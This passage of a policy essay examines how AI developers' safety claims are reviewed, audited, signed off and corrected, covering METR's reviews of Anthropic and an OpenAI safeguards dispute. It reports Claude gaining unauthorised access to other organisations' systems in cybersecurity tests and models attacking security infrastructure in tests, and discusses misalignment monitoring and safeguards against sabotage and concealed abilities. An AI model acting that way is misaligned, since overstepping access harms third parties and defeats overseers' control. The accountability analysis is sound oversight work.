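METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments since 2025. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 with METR, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR welcomed the exercise but warned that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to manipulate the review.

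In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published an updated review alongside the original, saying it expected the public report to change accordingly.

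Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

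On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and said they had relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

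The reviewers were much harsher about the evidence, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions. In response to its comments, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology, but changed no conclusions.

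### METR's November work on AI-accelerated research

METR had far more access for the two documents it published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, ending on October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units companies use to measure model usage), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

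In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier figures had understated its progress or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

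The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), assessed a different part of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It disagreed about the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed that threshold.

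In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

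The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was defensible as a statement of that estimate alone. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was comfortably below the threshold, and only the private version included the sentence that would have corrected this impression.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's work, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that it meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

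A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic to explain. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. But White (2026) refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". By then Anthropic had also told investors that it had met the threshold, though it based this on expected future models.

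The redactions hurt readers more than they hurt Anthropic. The company has seen the evidence and can judge whether METR read it correctly, so it can still reasonably take METR's conclusions into account. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

### The audits Illinois will require

METR's reviews were voluntary, and none was a general audit of whether Anthropic had complied with the law. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, which large frontier developers must undergo every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and independent, and must assess the company's internal controls as well as its compliance. The developer must then publish the results, with redactions for sensitive material.

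Competence may be the hardest requirement to meet, because nobody licenses AI safety auditors the way states license accountants. An accountant could confirm that an evaluation log exists without noticing that it records a crash, so an audit team will probably need both people who know how to test a company's controls and people who know how AI evaluations go wrong.

Independence could involve rules like those for financial auditors. The SEC bars accountants from owning shares in the companies they audit and from auditing their own work, and it requires the lead partner to leave a client's audit after five years. By the same reasoning, a firm that designed a developer's biological-weapons tests should not later audit those tests.

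Auditors often test controls over a company's accounts by following a single transaction from beginning to end. An auditor of an AI developer could do the same with a published claim by picking a sentence from a system card, asking for the test behind it, and looking for dated evidence that someone had read the logs before publication. This would quickly expose the unread logs in the biological-weapons study, but it might not reveal a case where someone had read the logs and misunderstood them.

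A court will learn more from a detailed audit report than from a short opinion that the controls were adequate. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required auditors to list any breaches they found and to assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real power. The lead auditor would also have had to sign the report. A developer that redacts a criticism and then describes the audit as clean takes a further risk under Illinois's law, because it has made a misleading statement of its own.

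Audits are also retrospective. A company that publishes a system card in March cannot have relied on an audit it receives in December, although the audit may show whether the process behind the card was working. Some claims are also too vague to audit. An auditor can establish whether two people approved a test result, but has much less to check in the claim that "the risk is low." Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are far too imprecise to verify cleanly, and that outsiders should focus on producing and publishing more evidence.

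California and New York require no audits, and California's legislators removed a proposed audit requirement from SB 53 late in drafting. The bill still requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to summarise outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new frontier model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so. Exaggerating an outsider's role may breach the ban on misleading statements about how a developer implements its framework.

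### When is it reasonable to rely on an outsider?

American tax law has a well-developed answer to the similar question of when taxpayers may rely on professional advice. Taxpayers who underpay can avoid certain penalties if they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, and many argue that they did because they followed an adviser's recommendations. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), doctors' companies had claimed improper deductions for life insurance plans. The US Tax Court held that relying on an adviser is reasonable only if the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise, the taxpayer supplied the necessary and accurate information, and the taxpayer actually relied on the adviser's judgement in good faith. The doctors failed this test because they had relied largely on the people selling the insurance.

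A court could adapt this test to safety statements. The reviews of 2026 suggest that it would also need to require the adviser's competence to match the claim. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that Anthropic uses as an evaluator, may be qualified to review a study of pathogens but not a claim that a model has no hidden aims.

Independence is more contested. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant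 who had lived with or dated someone at a client would usually have to step aside.

METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. A developer's power to withdraw access is more troubling, because an evaluator that expects to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if this conflict of interest is disclosed.

Evaluators also need enough access and time. Anthropic adopted better terms after METR had begun its lightweight October review. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

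OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. Six people from Apollo Research are spending four months at OpenAI to investigate whether its models try to subvert the controls on them. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI has narrowed the work, which may leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. If that happens, OpenAI could not reasonably treat the lack of a bad finding as reassurance.

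The outside evaluator's work also has to cover the claim the developer publishes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. A favourable result would support a claim that those evaluations were well designed, but it would not show that a model had passed them, much less that the model could not help with a biological weapon.

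Even a skilled evaluator with plenty of time depends on what the developer hands over. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing material for an outside evaluator exposed the gap, which is a benefit of the arrangement. But if Anthropic had sent METR only the transcripts from its first search, METR would have had little chance of finding the fourth incident.

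Finally, a developer has to address the outsider's objections. A critical review is a red flag, just as doubts about audited accounts were for WorldCom's underwriters. Anthropic has known since October 20 at the latest that METR considers the company's evidence on misalignment inadequate. Anthropic may disagree, but if it repeats the same claim on the same evidence, it should be able to produce a record of who considered METR's objections and why they rejected them.

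### Does a favourable review prove that the developer took care?

A developer with a favourable review has a decent argument that it took reasonable precautions. It invited experts to find fault, gave them confidential material and let them publish what they thought. Boots did much less when it relied on its pencil suppliers' promises. In both October and November, METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about catastrophic risk, so it would be hard to call that conclusion unreasonable.

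METR agreed partly for reasons that differed from Anthropic's, so the argument supports less than it seems to. If the risk was low in July mainly because the models were not capable enough, METR's agreement is weak evidence that Anthropic's safeguards work, and it does not carry over to a more capable model released in December.

A narrow review may also add very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one safety statement in ten has a serious fault and that reviewers never object to a sound one. If a thorough review catches 80% of serious faults, a statement that passes has about a 2% chance of containing one. If a quick review catches only 20%, the chance is still about 8%, only slightly below the original 10%. A developer that chose the quick review because it was less likely to find anything would also have trouble claiming good faith.

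Whether the developer pays an evaluator matters less than whether the evaluator's fee or future work depends on its findings, and whether the developer can suppress findings it dislikes. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and courts still let directors rely on those accounts. If a developer has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed, so they learn less from a favourable one. The same is true if it commissions three reviews and publishes only the most favourable. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because this makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

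A developer that cites a review should therefore disclose the review's limits in the same place: the model and dates covered, what the reviewers saw, who paid, what the company could veto or redact, and any important disagreement. The evaluator should be free to disclose them too, which gives the company less opportunity to oversell the result. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and describes this agreement as an essential part of the pilot.

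If Anthropic wrote that METR had "independently confirmed" that its models were safe, the October review would contradict it. It could accurately write: *METR read our internal report and, as its best guess, agreed that the risk in July 2026 was low, mainly because our models' abilities were limited. It did not think our evidence was good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.*

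## Who should sign a safety report, and what should each signature confirm?

Someone at the company has to approve every sentence it publishes about a review or test, but that person has rarely read the logs. The chief executive cannot check every result in a long system card, and an evaluator who ran one test cannot vouch for the whole document. In a sign-off chain, each person confirms part of the work. Listed companies, banks and boards of directors already have similar rules, and their failures show which signatures are useful.

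### Certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose chief executives denied knowing that the accounts were false. Section 302 of the act, published on GovInfo as *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, directed the SEC to require a public company's chief executive and finance chief to certify each annual and quarterly report. Both must state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement. They also take responsibility for controls that ensure others in the company tell them material information, according to the text on Justia.

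Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. The same two officers must certify that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, and one who does so wilfully faces up to 20 years and $5 million.

Neither section 302 nor section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to a system card. But annual reports often contain safety statements, and the section 302 certificate covers the whole report, so the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed AI developer must certify any claims it makes about the dangers of the company's models. Section 906 has less bearing on safety because it centres on finances.

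A certificate "based on knowledge" is weak if the signatory can plausibly claim that nobody told him anything. Richard Scrushy, who ran the American hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud. Scrushy argued that they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. (A judge in a later civil case found that he had known, and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.)

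Disclosure controls make that excuse harder to use. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* describes them as procedures to ensure that a company records, processes and summarises the information it has to report. Mondaq's *Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* notes that the SEC can act over inadequate controls even if no faulty disclosure resulted, and that serious deficiencies can support an allegation of recklessness.

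In 2021 the title insurer First American paid $487,616 to settle an SEC case. After a journalist told the company that its website exposed hundreds of millions of customer documents, executives issued public statements without knowing that the company's own security staff had found the flaw months earlier and failed to fix it. The SEC did not have to show that any executive had lied. But the judge in the SolarWinds case held that mistakes within a sensible system do not prove that the system is deficient.

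Many executives protect themselves with sub-certifications, in which lower-level employees confirm in writing the parts of the report they worked on. Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) points out that section 302 does not apply to those employees. A sub-certification is therefore only as reliable as the checking behind it. If the form asks a manager to confirm that "everything in my area is accurate", she can sign it without checking, just as the Tesco manager wrote "All special offers O.K." without looking at the shelf.

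### The duty of senior managers in British finance

British financial regulators consider what a manager did as well as what the manager knew. Banks have had to give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities since 2016, and most other financial firms have had to since 2019. If the firm breaks a rule in an area a manager is responsible for, the regulator can discipline that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The regulator has to prove that the manager did not take such steps. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they did, but it dropped the plan before it took effect.

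A failed computer project at the bank TSB in 2018 shows how the duty applies to sign-off. TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and many customers lost access to their money. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on the main supplier's assurance that it was ready without doing enough to check whether this was justified. An executive who collects a signed form from every evaluation team without asking what any of them checked makes much the same mistake.

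The duty does not apply to AI developers, but they could copy the statement of responsibilities. In the earlier example of the search tool that went down during a novice study, nobody had the job of comparing the outage record with the session times. A list naming one person responsible for each claim would have revealed that gap before publication.

### What the board must oversee

Directors of American companies have a weaker duty, developed by courts in Delaware, where Anthropic and Alphabet are incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid doctors for referrals, the Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. They are personally liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to oversee the company.

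Few shareholders won such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received worrying test results for years. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to pass on warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed even though Blue Bell said it had followed government food-safety rules. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

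The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors heard about safety only when managers chose to raise it, and that employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. They also alleged that a leading director had falsely told journalists that the board had provided prompt oversight. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn treated the director's statements as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing. The case settled for $237.5 million, paid by insurers, so the allegations never went to trial.

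This standard requires only good faith, so board members will usually escape personal liability for poor decisions if their committee meets regularly, receives bad news as well as good and keeps proper minutes. The state AI laws also require the company's statements to be reasonable, so proper minutes would not excuse a false statement. Officers have an oversight duty too, as the Court of Chancery confirmed in a 2023 case about McDonald's. An officer in charge of safety who learns of a red flag in that area must report it to more senior people.

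### Sign-off at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three developers' published procedures differ mainly in who decides and how much the board sees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July 8) sets out how the company approves its risk reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the role of its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results and safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not name most of the decision-makers, although Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) identifies one of the bodies involved.

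| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses or recommends | In-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses | The Safety Advisory Group | Unnamed legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | An "appropriate governance function"; the Launch Review forum approves model releases |
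| Role of directors | They receive the report and the internal feedback after approval | They can review a decision and reverse it | Some sit on a council alongside senior managers |
| How staff can object | Named or anonymous reports, with a choice of recipients | A policy on raising concerns | "Escalation procedures", without details |
| What the public sees | Redacted risk reports every three to six months, and system cards | System cards or similar reports, sometimes with redactions | Model cards, and separate safety reports for some models |

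OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI documents the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. A disagreement between the group and the chief executive should therefore leave a record.

Anthropic sends directors the internal feedback along with the report, so they do not have to rely on management's summary. This would be more helpful if it happened earlier, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer share the material only after they have approved the report. Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200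 employees, any of whom might notice a sentence that contradicts their own results.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, calls the new one-paragraph governance section "thin". Readers cannot tell from that section who accepted a risk, so if a statement proved false, the company would need internal records to show that a suitable person had considered it.

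All three procedures mostly address whether a model is safe enough to release, and none names a person who must compare the published wording with the results. A panel can correctly decide that a model is safe to release and still leave a false sentence in the system card. Anthropic's steps for drafting, criticising and approving apply to its risk reports but not to the system cards it publishes with new models.

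It also matters which document counts as a company's framework under the state laws. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53, so a departure from its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically breach that framework. OpenAI's framework for SB 53 is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026). The document refers readers to the appendix on the Safety Advisory Group for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. A state could therefore argue that the appendix is part of the framework, and that falsely claiming to have consulted the group would violate the ban on misdescribing compliance.

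### Internal auditors and anonymous reports

Internal auditors could check whether these procedures work in practice. They are employees but report to the board, not to senior management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) places them in the common Three Lines Model. The first line is the staff who build and sell the product and manage its risks. The second line supports and challenges the first, and the third, internal audit, checks both for the board. At an AI developer, an evaluation team might belong to the second line.

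Internal auditors can inspect a process before a release, whereas the yearly outside audits that Illinois will require come too late for most system cards. Internal auditors could choose ten sentences from a draft and ask to see the evidence for each. Schuett adds that they could receive whistleblowers' complaints and give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. He also warns that they slow the company down, that they may come to serve senior managers' interests, and that they are useful only if they can recognise a bad practice. An auditor who has only examined accounts would probably not notice that a test gave the model too few tools.

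In an October 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques (Anthropic, 2026). An internal auditor would look for lapses of this kind. Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed to track compliance better. A three-day delay would seldom make a claim of full compliance materially false, but omitting elicitation techniques might, because it affects what the test could have found.

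Evaluators could also object to a misleading safety statement through the anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide. The channel is open to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they believe in good faith that the company is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A misleading safety statement breaks the act. The text in AGORA also requires the company to send the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation, and to share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom the report accuses.

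LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the act. It generally doesn't cover contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. An employee acting in good faith can use the reporting channel, but the act protects them against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, although the employee can also sue.

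The quarterly schedule is a particular problem for safety reports. If an evaluator objects a week after the last update, directors might not hear about it for almost three months, and by then the company could have released the model and published the disputed sentence. A careful developer would send the board committee any objection to a draft safety report before publishing the report, and would let contractors use the channel too.

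### Seven signatures on one sentence

Suppose a developer has tested whether its new model can break into a simulated power-grid control network without human help. It wants to publish the sentence *In 400 attempts the model never completed the task.* In the following chain, each person confirms only what their job allows them to know.

| Who signs | What the signature confirms | For the 400-attempt sentence |
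|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | What happened in the test | The team counted every attempt it started, including any that crashed |
| Owner of the tested version | Which model the team tested | It is the model on release, or a list sets out the differences |
| Independent reviewer | Whether the results support the claim | The reviewer checked the grading and read transcripts |
| Framework owner | Whether the company ran the tests it promised and collected other teams' results | Every team that tested this ability has replied in writing |
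| Drafter | Whether the words match the evidence | The text gives the time limit, the tools and the number of separate prompts |
| Executive | Honest belief, after asking about problems | The executive believes the sentence and knows of no unanswered objection |
| Board committee | Whether the process works | Members have seen any dispute about the report that remains open |

Nobody signs a general statement that the report is accurate, so the evaluator does not have to know what other teams found, and the directors do not have to count attempts. The executive's certificate should also describe what the executive asked, because "to the best of my knowledge" alone rewards people for knowing little. One person could fill two roles at a small company, but the reviewer should not be the evaluator or report to whoever is responsible for the launch date.

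The drafter has the hardest job, because "never" suggests more than 400 failures can prove. If the attempts were independent, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.75%, by the calculation used earlier for safeguards. At that rate, an attacker with a few thousand tries might succeed several times. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. On that view, the drafter should not replace "never completed" with "cannot complete" in the summary.

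Developers do publish sentences like this one. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. An earlier model tried to attack it in 56% of the tests, while Astra "made no such attempts". OpenAI added that the figures came from test conditions without its cybersecurity safeguards and did not describe normal use. The number of tests matters as much as that caveat, because zero attempts in 20 independent tests would be compatible with a true rate of almost 14%.

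### What the evidence file keeps

The evidence file links each published claim to the work behind it, so that someone who joined the company last week could check the sentence without asking its author. For the 400-attempt sentence, it would contain:

- the protocol, the model's identifier and the settings;
- the log of every attempt, with a reason for each one the team excluded;
- the original grades and the reviewer's grades;
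- the replies from other teams, including those that found nothing;
- each draft of the sentence and the reason for each change;
- every objection, the answer to it and the name of whoever decided;
- the conditions that would make the claim out of date, such as a better set of hacking tools.

Objectors should write their own entries, and the drafter should not be able to edit or delete them. If a manager only wrote that "the team discussed some limitations," readers could not tell whether a tester had predicted the exact error that was later discovered. Anyone in the chain should also be able to sign with an exception, because an evaluator who can only approve or refuse will feel pressure to approve. An exception such as "I confirm the count but not the time limit" also gives the executive something specific to resolve.

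When developers redact a published document, SB 53 requires them to keep the unredacted version for five years. It does not expressly require them to keep test logs. Five years would be a sensible minimum for keeping the whole file, since a developer may have to explain a sentence long after the person who wrote it has left.

The file should be an ordinary business record that the company is willing to show a court, though lawyers can give separate advice on liability. Some companies may want lawyers to run the process so that legal privilege keeps the objections secret. That would make it harder to defend themselves by showing reasonable care, because American courts generally do not let a party rely on part of a privileged record to prove its good conduct and withhold the rest.

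### A hidden grading error

Suppose the model completed the task in 12 of the 400 attempts, but the grading program recorded them as failures because it did not recognise the unusual route the model took. The published sentence is then false, and the error is probably material, because a 3% success rate at breaking into a power grid is very different from zero.

The company has a good defence if it checked properly. Suppose the reviewer ran a second grading program, written by a different team, on all 400 attempts, and it missed the same 12 successes. Experts then read 50 transcripts at random and drew none of the 12, which would occur about one time in five. Everyone who signed would have believed the sentence and had good grounds for it.

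The experts' sample would have been weak support for "never" on its own. If the model had succeeded only once, a random sample of 50 would have missed that success seven times out of eight, and one success makes "never" false. To justify the word, the company needs some check on every attempt. If it relied on a single program and nobody read a transcript, it would still meet the good-faith condition but would probably fail the reasonableness condition.

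### A contrary result in another team

Now suppose the grading was correct, but a separate security team had given the same model better tools and seen it complete the task twice in 60 attempts. The sentence is true of the 400 attempts, but most readers would take it to mean that the company had not seen the model succeed. It is misleading for the same reason that the opinion about lawful conduct in *Omnicare* would be misleading if that company's lawyers had advised the opposite.

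The company's defence depends on whether anyone asked the security team for its results. Under the chain, the framework owner has to get a written reply from every team that tested the ability, because a team that doesn't reply may have found nothing, never looked or never seen the request. If the security team replied that it had no results because it had not yet analysed its 60 attempts, the company could argue that it made a reasonable inquiry. It would still have to explain why it neither waited for the analysis nor mentioned that further tests were under way.

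If nobody asked, the company would have trouble calling the statement reasonable, even if a court declined to combine what the two teams knew. The failure would resemble the one at First American, where the people writing the public statement did not hear what the security staff had found. If the security team did report its two successes and the drafter left them out to make the result look better, the company would also fail the good-faith condition.

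### An objection overruled to keep a release date

In the third case, the evaluator notices that the test software stopped each attempt after ten minutes. In 90 of the 400, the model was still making progress when time ran out. She asks for two days to repeat those attempts without the limit. The executive replies that the launch is on Thursday and publishes the sentence unchanged. Later tests show that the model usually succeeds within half an hour.

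This company has the weakest defence of the three. The evaluator pointed out a specific warning sign, the check would have taken few resources, and the executive's reason for refusing had nothing to do with whether she was right. The executive may have sincerely expected the repeat to change nothing, so bad faith is not certain. But if the executive also signed a statement that there were no unanswered objections, that statement was false, and the state would have written proof of it.

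A company can overrule an objection, but the file has to show that somebody answered it on its merits. If two experienced colleagues had examined the 90 attempts and found that the model was repeating a method that could not work, the company could rely on their reasons even if those reasons turned out to be mistaken. Justice Kagan made a similar allowance for the case of the junior lawyer whose six senior colleagues disagree.

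The executive could also have kept the launch date and had the company publish this instead: *In 400 attempts of up to ten minutes each, the model never completed the task. In 90 of them it was still making progress when time ran out.* That would have been accurate, but readers would have asked why the company was releasing the model before testing it with more time.

### Correcting a report after publication

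Securities law distinguishes between a statement that was false when made and one that became false later. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the federal appeals court in Chicago accepted a duty to correct. If a company makes a factual statement it believes is true, then discovers that it was false when made, it must correct the statement within a reasonable time. The court rejected a duty to update statements that were true when made but later became false.

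The appeals court in Philadelphia recognises a narrow duty to update earlier statements. In *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997), the company had published a guideline for how much debt it would carry, then negotiated a purchase that would push its debt well above that level. The court let investors argue that Quaker should have revised the guideline.

The 12 missed successes would call for a correction, because the model could already do the task when the company published the sentence. If instead someone builds a better hacking tool in June and the model succeeds with it, the March sentence still accurately describes the March test. The company would at most have a duty to update it, and in securities law, whether it had that duty would depend on the court.

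SB 53 has no express deadline for correcting a safety report. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An error in a system card is not usually such an incident. The ban on misleading statements still gives developers a strong reason to correct the error, because anyone at the company who repeats it after the company has found it makes a new statement.

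The developers' own commitments mostly concern changes in risk. OpenAI promises to update its report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. It also decides at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. Google DeepMind conducts another internal review when a safety case, its structured argument that a model is safe enough, changes materially. Anthropic covers changes in its safeguards in the next risk report, which may be months away. These schedules are reasonable for gradual changes but too slow for correcting a false statement about a weapon or a power grid.

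Any signer, employee, contractor or outside evaluator should be able to trigger a correction. The independent reviewer should then decide whether the doubt is serious enough for a public notice. The executive who approved the sentence has an interest in defending it, so they should be able to appeal to the board committee but not veto the notice.

When a listed American company concludes that investors should no longer rely on its published accounts because of an error, it must announce this within four business days, even if it does not yet know the correct figures. The same deadline could work for an AI developer, which would mark the 400-attempt sentence as unreliable by then and publish the new count when it is ready. If the error means that the model is dangerous, restricting access is more urgent than publishing a notice.

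The correction should keep the old wording visible, give the cause and the date of discovery, and go to customers and regulators who received the original claim. The company also has to check its other statements for the same fault. A grading program that missed 12 successes for one model may have missed some for its predecessors, and the same result may appear in an annual report that the chief executive has certified.

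## How do these tests apply to the disputes of 2026?

OpenAI faced two serious accusations about its safety statements in 2026. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused it of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. In November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that its assurances about monitoring and secure testing had misled the public. As of early December, no ruling on either accusation is known, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence that would settle them.

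### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models at that level, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

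OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but pointed out that it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which measure something related to that ability, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

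Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified an ambiguous rule before the release.

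Both sides agree that OpenAI rated the model as high risk. OpenAI defends the release by arguing that the safeguards were unnecessary, and it does not claim to have applied them. The two sides disagree about what the framework required and whether the model had the autonomy that OpenAI says would have triggered the safeguards. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

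### May a developer rely on its own reading of an unclear promise?

SB 53's exception covers only statements, not a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI could owe a penalty for leaving them out even if it sincerely believed they were optional. Its sincerity might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

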